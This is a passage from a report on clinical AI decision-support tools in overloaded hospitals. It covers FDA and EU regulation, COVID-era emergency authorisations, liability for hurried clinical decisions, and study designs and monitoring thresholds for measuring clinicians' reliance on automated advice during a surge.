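The main change is that FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, but its maker can sell it as if it were exempt. Software for urgent decisions can't benefit, because it also fails the fourth condition.

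FDA can now treat two otherwise identical tools differently depending on how urgent the situation is. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not regulate this software, but would if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Similarly, FDA does not intend to regulate software that recommends either a surgeon or conservative treatment for chronic back pain, but it does regulate software that makes these recommendations for back pain after an accident.

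Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA cites only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The criticism of the evidence is fair, because FDA presents the effect of urgency as a fact, while experiments with clinicians are less clear. In the pathology experiment, hurried participants relied on the AI slightly more but made harmful changes no more often. FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on urgency increasing reliance, though. The legal test is whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and someone without time can't do that, whether they accept the advice or ignore it.

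### A sepsis alert and a list of cholesterol drugs

Two of FDA's examples show how the rule works. One is software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. The other is software that might help a doctor at a routine visit by suggesting cholesterol-lowering drugs based on a patient's cholesterol levels and demographic details.

| Condition | Sepsis alert | List of cholesterol drugs |
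|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, unless it uses frequent readings | Met |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a recommendation | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnosis | Met, because it offers options |
| Professional can review the basis | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Met, if the software explains its suggestions |
| Result | Regulated as a device | Exempt |

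The guidance doesn't name products, but its description of the sepsis alert would fit the Epic model that Michigan switched off.

The FDA judges urgency by what the maker intends the software for, not by how busy the hospital is. One of its examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure, and the FDA assumes that the professional using it will have enough time to understand the underlying guidelines. That may be true on a normal day. If a proper review takes two minutes per patient, a doctor needs 24 minutes to review 12 patients and 44 minutes to review 22. If the doctor stops reading the explanations during a surge, the software remains exempt, although the reason for exempting it no longer holds.

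The fourth condition is also little help when software fails to warn about a problem, because a missing alert gives clinicians no recommendation to review. Yet FDA includes omission errors in its definition of automation bias. FDA treats warnings about drug interactions and allergies as exempt if clinicians can review their basis, but many students in the Australian prescribing experiment made omission errors with this kind of software.

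### What FDA allowed during the pandemic

In spring 2020, the FDA relaxed its rules so that hospitals could get useful devices sooner. In March, it let makers of some monitoring devices expand the devices' uses without first notifying the agency, so that clinicians could monitor more patients remotely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New FDA Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Patient Monitoring Devices*. The devices had to be non-invasive and already cleared by the FDA.

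A similar policy for imaging followed on 23 April. *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices* (Mezher, 2020) reports that companies could add functions for measuring the lungs or identifying signs of COVID-19 to their image analysis software. Such changes normally require a new submission to FDA. The most common kind, a 510(k), has to show that a product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The policy, as quoted by AAPM, an association of medical physicists, mainly required changes to be limited, to address urgent needs related to COVID-19 and to create no "undue risk". FDA recommended ways to validate the changes but didn't check the results before hospitals used the software.

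Companies with new tools could apply for an emergency use authorisation. To grant one, FDA must conclude that a product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, which is a lower standard than for ordinary approval. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* lists two products for "predictive screening": CLEWICU, authorised in May 2020, and COViage, authorised that September. Both predicted which patients would develop breathing failure or unstable blood pressure.

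FDA authorised CLEWICU based on retrospective clinical validation, which tests software on past patients' records, and human factors validation, which tests whether staff can use it properly. Neither shows whether patients do better when staff see the predictions. According to FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), dated 15 June, the model for respiratory failure detected 53.7 percent of cases, and only 4.7 percent of its warnings were correct, so staff would have had to respond to about 21 warnings to find one true case. MedTech Dive had earlier reported 5.5 percent, or about 18 warnings per case. On 30 June, FDA (2020) let the company amend its accuracy tables to reflect corrections to the validation tests, which means some of the figures published during the first month were wrong.

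FDA expected CLEWICU to reduce contact between staff and patients, because clinicians could see a patient's risk from another room. This could protect staff from infection, but a doctor who stays outside has less first-hand information to check the prediction against. FDA also warned patients that the software could not predict sudden deterioration, such as that caused by a blood clot in the lungs, so a patient with a low score could still be in danger.

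*AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the evidence for COViage included a study of 197 patients in five hospitals, in which it performed better than a simple scoring system that clinicians commonly use. The software calculated its prediction once, as soon as a patient's age, gender and five vital signs were all in the record. The FDA told clinicians to use the prediction only after a positive PCR test. If the test took a day, the prediction was a day old before they could use it, and the patient's condition might have changed considerably.

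FDA (2020) authorised COViage only as an addition to normal patient monitoring, and warned against basing decisions on it alone. This made the clinician's judgement an important safeguard for an urgent decision, although FDA's later guidance assumes that clinicians rarely have time to review software's advice on such decisions. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the guidance uses the lack of time as a reason for FDA to assess the software itself. But in 2020, FDA assessed these tools with less evidence than usual, when clinicians also had less time to catch mistakes.

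There were good reasons to accept this. A full trial could have taken longer than the first wave, and hospitals were already using other scores that nobody had tested on COVID-19 patients. Under an authorisation, the company at least had to submit evidence, and staff received a fact sheet with the error rates. The imaging policy offered less protection, because companies decided for themselves whether a change created undue risk.

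### After the emergency

The public health emergency was due to end on 11 May 2023. FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) kept the imaging policy in force for another 180 days, until 7 November. To keep selling their modified products after that, makers generally had to apply for ordinary review. Emergency authorisations did not end automatically with the public health emergency, because FDA has to announce their termination in advance.

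On 19 October 2023, the FDA replaced its pandemic policy on remote monitoring with one that has no end date. The new policy still lets companies make certain changes to remote monitoring hardware and software without the usual review, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices* (2023).

In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration proposed making several of the pandemic changes permanent, which would have exempted some AI products from review. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked "adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. Emergency use alone does not provide that support, because a hospital that used a tool for a year without a reported accident may have had a safe tool, or staff too busy to notice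 and report its mistakes.

CLEWICU went through ordinary review during the pandemic. In February 2021, the FDA cleared it to predict unstable blood pressure, which it could do up to eight hours in advance, according to Brusco (2021). The clearance did not cover the respiratory failure model, whose warnings had rarely been correct.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

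In the United States, a tool can be subject to regulation because its users lack time to check it. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk tools whether or not users have that time, and requires makers to help users check the tools and stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may not be enough, since even physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI followed a chatbot's errors. The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't say how much time they need. It is more specific about some uses of facial recognition, for which two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

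European data protection law may set a stricter standard. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, explain that people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to official guidance, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has considered all the relevant data. A doctor who approves 40 recommendations in ten minutes has the authority to change them but can hardly have considered all the data for each one in 15 seconds.

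The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If a surge came in the winter of 2026–27, European hospitals would still have the older product safety rules, but not the AI Act's oversight requirements.

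### Who answers for a hurried decision

Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. She follows the department's guideline to use an AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76 percent chance of one condition, which fits the symptoms, so she starts treatment. But the patient has a different condition, for which this treatment is dangerous.

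Under ordinary negligence law, the doctor may be at fault if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But the hospital told her to use the system and gave her little time to question it. Overruling it may feel to her like rejecting a senior colleague's phone advice. In England, the patient could sue the hospital, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care. The patient could perhaps also sue the software's developer there. Working out who was at fault could be slow and expensive.

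Some governments protected clinicians from such claims during the pandemic. In the United States, the PREP Act protected people from most lawsuits over their use of authorised COVID-19 products, except for wilful misconduct. This probably covered doctors who used COViage in the way the FDA had authorised. A New York law of April 2020 gave clinicians broader protection if the pandemic had affected how they treated patients. It excluded gross negligence, but did not count decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources as gross negligence. The state repealed it a year later. In the UK, the Coronavirus Act 2020 let the government pay some negligence claims arising from pandemic work, which protected clinicians while patients could still sue.

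Immunity is fair to a doctor who has no time to check, but it can leave an injured patient without compensation. Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand, where patients can receive payment for an unexpected treatment injury without proving negligence. Doctors might also report a tool's mistakes more openly if doing so did not expose them to a lawsuit. However, no-fault compensation would cost more because more patients would qualify, and hospitals and developers might have less reason to prevent errors.

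A doctor who rejects a tool's advice may also face legal trouble. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed something serious on a scan. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem than if it had agreed with the radiologist. When it had flagged the problem, they did so 72.9 percent of the time in a brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in a lung cancer case. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

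In both cases, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the results don't show that doctors get into trouble for correctly overruling a tool, or that they would be safe following bad advice. But a doctor has to decide before knowing who is right. If an AI flags a scan that looks normal, ordering another test may seem safer than dismissing the warning. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans for this reason. During a surge, those scans would add to the queue and take scanner time from other patients.

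Rechecking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, according to other research by Bernstein and colleagues, but Bettelheim questions whether doctors can find the time. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure could help doctors decide whether to trust a tool and defend that decision if they are taken to court.

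### Should the clinician's review be the main safeguard?

The best argument for relying on clinicians rather than the regulator is that clinicians see the patient. The FDA can assess a tool only on the evidence available at the time, and no review in 2018 could have tested a sepsis model on patients with COVID-19. At Michigan, nurses noticed the problem. Requiring FDA review of every reminder and drug list would also delay useful software, often for little benefit.

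Relying on clinicians to catch a tool's errors works less well when the tool gives no sign that it has failed, when the law makes it risky to disagree with it, or when there is no time to check. A rushed check can make decisions worse. It can also be unfair to hold clinicians responsible for errors they couldn't realistically prevent. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators.

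Clinicians' review is a reasonable main safeguard for a tool's list of cholesterol drugs at a routine visit, but a poor one for the same list in an overloaded hospital. The FDA's classification of a tool does not change when a ward fills up, so the hospital has to notice when staff no longer have time to review the tool's advice. It could then switch the tool off, limit it to simple cases or have someone away from the bedside check samples of its output.

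## How to study a tool's safety while hospitals are overloaded

If a hospital makes more mistakes during a surge, it can't easily tell whether an automated tool contributed to them. The patients, the staff and the way clinicians use the tool all change within a few weeks, so comparing mistakes before and during the surge doesn't isolate the tool's effect.

Clinicians also have no time for research, and a doctor with twenty-two patients won't fill in a questionnaire after every alert. The most informative comparison shows clinicians the tool's output for some patients and not for others, which is hardest to defend when staff are desperate for help. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem even for software that runs in the background, since the software may produce a useful warning that nobody treating the patient receives. No study design solves all of these problems, so a hospital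 will probably need more than one.

### Simulated patients

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice from an AI. In a London simulation suite, 38 intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The suite had a mannequin, a working bedside monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined each patient and chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's doses, and the doctors could change their own. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

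The researchers had made up the AI's advice. It was safe for four of the six patients, but for the other two at least one dose was far too high or too low. The doctors believed the system was real and knew that its developers had tested it only on past data.

Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 percent if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure. A senior colleague may not be free on an overloaded ward, so 83 percent is the safer number to plan with. Junior doctors would be affected most, since they asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors.

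Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

Doctors may also stop too many safe recommendations. If a tool gave unsafe advice for 5 patients in 100, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 4 of those 5 recommendations and about 28 of the 95 safe ones. Stopping safe recommendations doesn't necessarily harm patients, because nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the doctor's own choice may be just as good, but every stop takes time.

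Some of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable recordings from 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe. They showed no clear increase in attention to its explanations, but the sample was too small to rule one out. How useful doctors said an explanation was was unrelated to how much they had looked at it, which is a good reason to record what clinicians do as well as asking them afterwards.

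The doctors were under no time pressure and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues say this may have made them easier to catch. Doctors in a surge would therefore probably stop fewer than 83 percent of unsafe doses.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the doctors to a busier version of the same session. The original allowed 45 minutes for six patients. The busy version could allow 25, which doctors would divide among the patients as they liked, as they would with a real queue. The nurse could interrupt with questions about other patients, and the senior colleague might take ten minutes to call back. Making all these changes at once would come closest to a surge, but would not show which one mattered. The researchers should also ask doctors how demanding the session felt, since the supposedly complex cases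 in the Australian prescribing experiment turned out to be barely more difficult than the simple ones.

Simulation is still artificial, but it lets researchers give doctors dangerous advice on purpose, which they can't do with real patients.

### Running the tool unseen

In silent mode, a hospital runs a tool on its live patients but hides the output from the clinicians treating them. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to each patient. This takes almost no work at the bedside, so it suits a surge, and it can show within weeks whether a new disease has made the tool less accurate. Hiding the output also prevents it from changing the outcomes used to judge the tool. In live use, if staff respond to a correct warning and the patient recovers, the warning can look like a false alarm.

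Silent-mode studies, which hide the tool's output from clinicians, can't measure reliance because clinicians can't follow or ignore advice they haven't seen. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* mentions the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage of hiding the output. But a study that hides the output also can't show how much automation bias the tool would cause once clinicians see it.

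Accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose one tool is wrong for 10 percent of patients, but its mistakes are so obvious that clinicians follow only a tenth of them. Another is wrong for 4 percent, but clinicians follow half of its mistakes:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02

The second tool looks much better in silent mode but leads to twice as many wrong decisions.

A silent run can still provide a baseline for studying reliance later. Suppose doctors admit 70 percent of the patients whom a hidden score marks as high-risk, and 78 percent once they can see the score. If the patients and the pressure on beds have stayed the same, the tool probably accounts for at most 8 points of the 78 percent agreement.

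*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians had found in the same patients. The evaluations included little about how people would use the tool. No formal guidelines existed, which Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A hospital therefore has to decide for itself how long the silent run will last and who will establish the right answer for each patient. It should also decide in advance what a researcher must do if they see a hidden warning about a patient still on the ward.

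### The first weeks of live use

After a silent run, a hospital may let a small number of clinicians use the tool on real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for such studies. More than 150 experts from 18 countries helped develop it.

Several items deal with how clinicians use the tool. Researchers should report how often clinicians used it, whether they used it as intended, how far they agreed with it, why they departed from its advice and when it changed their minds. They should give the rate and apparent causes of significant errors, and say whether anyone could correct those errors and how the errors might have affected patients. They should also report any harm they observed, including indirect harm, and how users' performance changed with practice.

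A study can follow the whole DECIDE-AI checklist and still be poor, because the checklist covers what researchers report, not how they carry out the study. A comparison group is optional, since early studies are usually too small to prove that a tool works. Not having one is a serious gap during a surge, because researchers might find that clinicians followed 9 of a tool's 12 wrong recommendations but not know how many of those mistakes the clinicians would have made without the tool.

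The checklist also doesn't mention staffing or workload by name. A study during a surge should report the number of patients per clinician on each shift, so readers can tell whether the results come from a quiet week or an overloaded one. Hospitals may change the tool during an early study if they report when and why. They can then raise an alert's threshold when staff can't keep up, although every change leaves less data on each version.

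### What RECOVERY asked of busy hospitals

The British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments showed that overloaded hospitals can take part in randomised research if it makes very little work for them. The trial began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that recruitment started on 19 March 2020, that the trial had randomised 11,303 patients by 8 June, and that the organisers announced their results on dexamethasone on 16 June. The drug, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators.

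Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, explain how the organisers of the RECOVERY trial limited the work for hospital staff. Staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. They completed a one-page electronic form when a patient joined and another when the patient died, left hospital or reached 28 days. The organisers got most other information from more than 40 national datasets. According to the trial's protocol (2020), this simplicity was meant to let hospitals take part even if they "suddenly become overloaded".

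Software is harder to test than a drug because it works through clinicians, who may treat some patients with it and others without it. A hospital can randomize which patients get the tool, which wards get it, or when each ward starts using it, and each design has different weaknesses in a surge.

If a hospital randomises by patient, the software calculates its output for everyone but displays it for only half. The same staff treat both groups in the same week, so the surge affects both equally. However, clinicians may learn from the outputs they see and apply that to the other patients, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. When an alert is hidden, they could also assume the tool found no problem, so the screen has to show clearly that the tool is off for that patient.

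This design can also measure automation bias in real care without anyone planting an error. Once researchers know the right answers, they pick out the cases the tool got wrong and compare clinicians who saw its output with those who did not. The invented figures below show how often clinicians also made the wrong decision in these cases.

| | Output hidden | Output shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
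| Quiet shifts | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Busy shifts | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

Of the 14-point rise in errors, from 26 to 40 percent, 8 points would have occurred without the tool, and 6 came from growth in its misleading effect. If researchers had not hidden some of the outputs, they might have blamed all 14 points on greater reliance. The comparison within each row is fair because researchers randomly chose who saw the output. Comparing the rows is less certain because nobody can randomly assign a hospital to be overloaded.

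For an alert that a whole team responds to, it may be more practical to randomise by ward. But patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. The study needs more patients by this factor:

1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation between patients on the same ward

A study that randomizes whole wards needs more patients than one that randomizes individual patients, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, it needs 1.98 times as many. A surge makes the wards harder to compare when the hospital converts wards or moves staff who have used the tool to wards that don't have it.

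The hospital can also introduce the tool on every ward in stages, in a random order. This is easier to defend because no ward goes without it permanently, and the technicians may only be able to install it on a few wards a week anyway. Other things may improve in the meantime, as survival from COVID-19 did during 2020, and make a useless tool appear to save lives. Researchers therefore have to compare wards with and without the tool in the same week, which they can no longer do once every ward has it.

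Withholding a tool is less objectionable if nobody knows whether it works. Many people wanted the drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients in 2020, but the RECOVERY trial found that it did not help and may have done harm, so patients who went without it lost nothing. If a tool has already proved useful, researchers can give it to everyone and randomise how they present it, for example whether clinicians see its output before or after recording their own opinion.

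### The same clinicians on busy and quiet shifts

A hospital that can't randomise can compare how the same clinicians use a tool on busy and quiet shifts. It may already have the records it needs, and comparing each clinician with themselves accounts for some being more careful than others.

The main problem is that busy shifts often bring sicker patients, whose cases are harder. Suppose clinicians make mistakes in 2 percent of easy cases and 12 percent of hard ones, however busy they are. If hard cases make up a fifth of the work on quiet shifts and half of it on busy ones, the overall error rates are:

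quiet shifts: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

busy shifts: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%

The error rate has nearly doubled, although nobody has become hastier or more reliant on the tool. Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients who were equally ill, but the record may not show everything that made a case difficult. Measuring how busy a clinician was by the number of other patients who arrived in the same hour can also help, since that number usually has little to do with how ill a given patient is. During an epidemic, however, patients can arrive in greater numbers and also be more severely ill.

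The tool may also be less accurate on busy days, and managers may put their best staff on the hardest shifts. Even a perfect comparison would cover only the workloads the hospital has experienced. If its busiest shift had 16 patients per doctor, the data would provide little evidence about a shift with 22.

### What to record

All of these designs except silent mode require knowing what clinicians did with the tool's output. Record systems can collect much of this information automatically. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* notes that such measurements don't interrupt staff and may be less distorted than reports from people who know somebody is watching.

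| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | Output that a clinician accepted too quickly to have read | A window can be open while nobody is reading it |
| Edits | Which of the tool's errors the clinician corrected | A clinician may improve the wording and miss the error |
| Overrides | Whether clinicians reject more or less advice than before | An override can be right or wrong |
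| Outcomes when the tool was wrong | Whether its errors reached patients | Somebody has to establish the right answer |

Edits are easiest to measure when the tool drafts text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compares 919 replies by 100 physicians with the software's drafts, using a score for shared words. Replies that made substantial use of the draft scored 86 percent, while those that physicians started from a blank page scored 16 percent. Two replies to the same question will share some words anyway, so a low score doesn't prove the physician used the draft.

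Outcomes when the tool was wrong are the most useful measure, but they take the most work to collect. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya that used a chatbot-like assistant. They found that the assistant had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and that 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 visits, the final record fully resolved a risk in the clinician's first notes. Clinicians had left 62 percent of notes unchanged, but researchers could not have detected the harm or the benefit from that figure alone. Some of the 67 harmful recommendations may have matched what the clinician already intended, so researchers need the first version of each note as well as the last.

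*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers depend too much on measuring whether clinicians agree with a tool. A doctor may follow only part of its advice, which a yes-or-no measure can't capture. A wrong diagnosis from the tool may prompt a test that leads to the right one. Agreement can also be meaningless, as when an alert recommends a treatment that the doctor has just ordered. Results for a tool that gives alerts may not apply to one that gives a second opinion.

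The intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues supports part of this argument. Doctors stopped unsafe advice almost three times as often as safe advice, but their reliance, calculated as a fraction, did not differ significantly between the two. Researchers who had measured only the fraction would have missed the doctors' ability to recognise danger.

Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measures of reliance, and a safety study needs them to find out how often clinicians follow wrong output. But it should also record the clinician's first opinion and any tests or calls for help before the final decision. These records matter even more in a surge, when clinicians may be unable to check a misleading suggestion with another test because the scanner is fully booked.

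### When clinicians stop reporting mistakes

Hospitals often ask clinicians to report a tool's errors, but *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) shows that such reports can quickly become rare. A hospital in Brussels built an assistant that summarises patients' records and answers questions about them. Clinicians could rate each answer and give a reason. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8 percent. The hospital then offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it but rated fewer than 1 percent of its answers.

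The pilot's volunteers were probably unusually keen, and they knew that researchers wanted their opinions. Griot and colleagues also suggest that rating an answer competes with patient care on a busy ward. A surge in patients would presumably reduce the number of ratings further, perhaps just as the assistant began to make more mistakes. A manager who looked only at complaints might then think the assistant had improved.

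Voluntary reports work for some problems. Nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its sepsis alert, but an excess of alerts is much easier to notice than something missing from a summary.

Griot and colleagues propose checking a sample of conversations, or having a second model look for unsafe answers. A second model can check every answer but may miss the same errors as the first. Checking a random sample can find errors that nobody has noticed. If 1 percent of answers contain a serious error, a reviewer who checks 300 random answers has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per answer, the review takes 25 hours, but a clinician isolating at home could do it.

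### How many decisions a study needs

Many studies of hurried clinicians are too small to detect a dangerous change. Suppose that clinicians with enough time let a tool overturn 7 percent of their judgements from right to wrong, as in the pathology experiment, and that a surge raises this to 10 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of judgements they need in each condition is approximately:

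n = 7.84 × [0.07 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The number 7.84 comes from the two chances the researchers have chosen. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by luck, and the last term is the square of the difference they want to detect. The pathology experiment had 280 judgements in each condition, which would give researchers only about a 25 percent chance of detecting the rise to 10 percent. The smallest rise they could reliably detect is a doubling to 14 percent.

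The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but one clinician's judgements tend to resemble each other, so it needs the same correction as for patients on one ward. With ten judgements per clinician and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the study needs about 1,960 judgements, or 196 clinicians, in each condition. It would need fewer if every clinician worked under both conditions.

The same formula gives the numbers for other differences, again assuming independent judgements.

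| What changes | From | To | Judgements needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements overturned, among all judgements | 7% | 10% | 1,350 |
| Right judgements overturned, among cases with wrong advice | 17% | 24% | 520 |
| Unsafe advice that doctors stop | 83% | 70% | 160 |

The second row starts from the rate among Goddard's general practitioners. Looking only at cases with wrong advice reduces the number of judgements to analyse, but in a real hospital researchers have to wait for those cases to occur. If a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, they need about 10,400 outputs to get 520 wrong ones. Bolton's hospital, with 45,000 chest X-rays a year, would take 12 weeks to collect that many on busy shifts alone, and the first wave might be over by then. Several hospitals would have to collect data in the same way and pool the results.

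The third row starts from Festor and colleagues' result. If each doctor saw two unsafe cases, a simulation would need about 80 doctors in the busy version and 80 in the ordinary one. That is four times as many as they recruited, but a few large hospitals could manage it before a surge.

### A protocol on standby

A hospital can write a study protocol and get it approved in advance, so that the study is ready to start when the hospital becomes overloaded. This gives the ethics committee time to consider whether the hospital may hide a tool's output from some clinicians, and the data protection officer time to decide who may see the logs. The hospital should tell staff what the system records about them and promise not to use these records for discipline, because clinicians who fear punishment may leave a window open on screen just to appear thorough.

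The protocol can't list every tool in advance, since a new disease may bring new software. RECOVERY's protocol for testing drugs allowed the organisers to add treatments as evidence emerged. A hospital could similarly approve one procedure each for alerts, image readers and drafted text, and add particular products later.

The study should start automatically when the hospital becomes too full, for example when occupancy exceeds 110 percent of its normal staffed beds for three days in a row. A hospital may also be overloaded because half its nurses are ill, so a limit on patients per nurse would be a sensible second trigger. A fixed rule ensures the study includes the first difficult days, which busy managers might otherwise miss. The logs should run all year to provide a baseline, and an ordinary winter peak would be a good time to rehearse.

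Once the study starts, the software randomises patients and records what clinicians do, so clinicians have no extra forms to fill in at the bedside. People away from the ward check a weekly sample of outputs. A small independent committee sees the results as they come in, as in the RECOVERY trial, and can recommend changes.

The protocol also needs a rule for switching the tool off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports little published evidence on how organisations monitor and retire their models, so hospitals have few examples to copy. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes one way to set a limit in advance. Before a trial of AI note-taking, the organisers measured how often clinicians used the tool and set the minimum acceptable rate at three standard deviations below the average. They used this limit to decide who should keep a licence, but a hospital could use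 the same method to set a safety limit.

The sepsis alerts of 2020 show how this might work. The 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied averaged about 40 alerts a day each before the pandemic. If daily counts vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so an upper limit three standard deviations above the average is 40 + 3 × 6.3, or 59. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals averaged 57 alerts a day each, which was still below this limit.

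If the limit had been adjusted for the falling number of inpatients, the alerts would have exceeded it sooner. Two weeks after the first case, the average hospital had 286 inpatients, who would have triggered about 27 alerts a day at the old rate. The upper limit would have been 42, and there were 43. Michigan paused its alert a week or two after that. Real counts vary more than they would by chance alone, so each hospital should calculate its limit from its own records.

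Counting alerts does not reveal wrong diagnoses or faulty drafts, so the hospital also needs a limit on errors. Suppose a tool is normally wrong 5 percent of the time, and a reviewer checks 50 random outputs a week. The hospital could pause the tool if six or more are wrong. If the tool is working normally, this will happen by chance in about 4 percent of weeks. If its error rate rises to 20 percent, the first weekly sample has a 95 percent chance of triggering a pause. At five minutes per output, the check takes about four hours a week. A single error that seriously harms a patient should lead to an immediate review, whatever the weekly count.

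The protocol should name a person who can pause the tool at any hour, other than the vendor or anyone whose research depends on keeping it running. Every ward has to know when the tool is paused, and nurses may need to go back to checking patients at fixed times. The software can keep running in silent mode while the reviewer continues to take weekly samples. The hospital could switch the tool back on after two samples in a row with no more than three errors each, if the wards again have enough staff to check its output.
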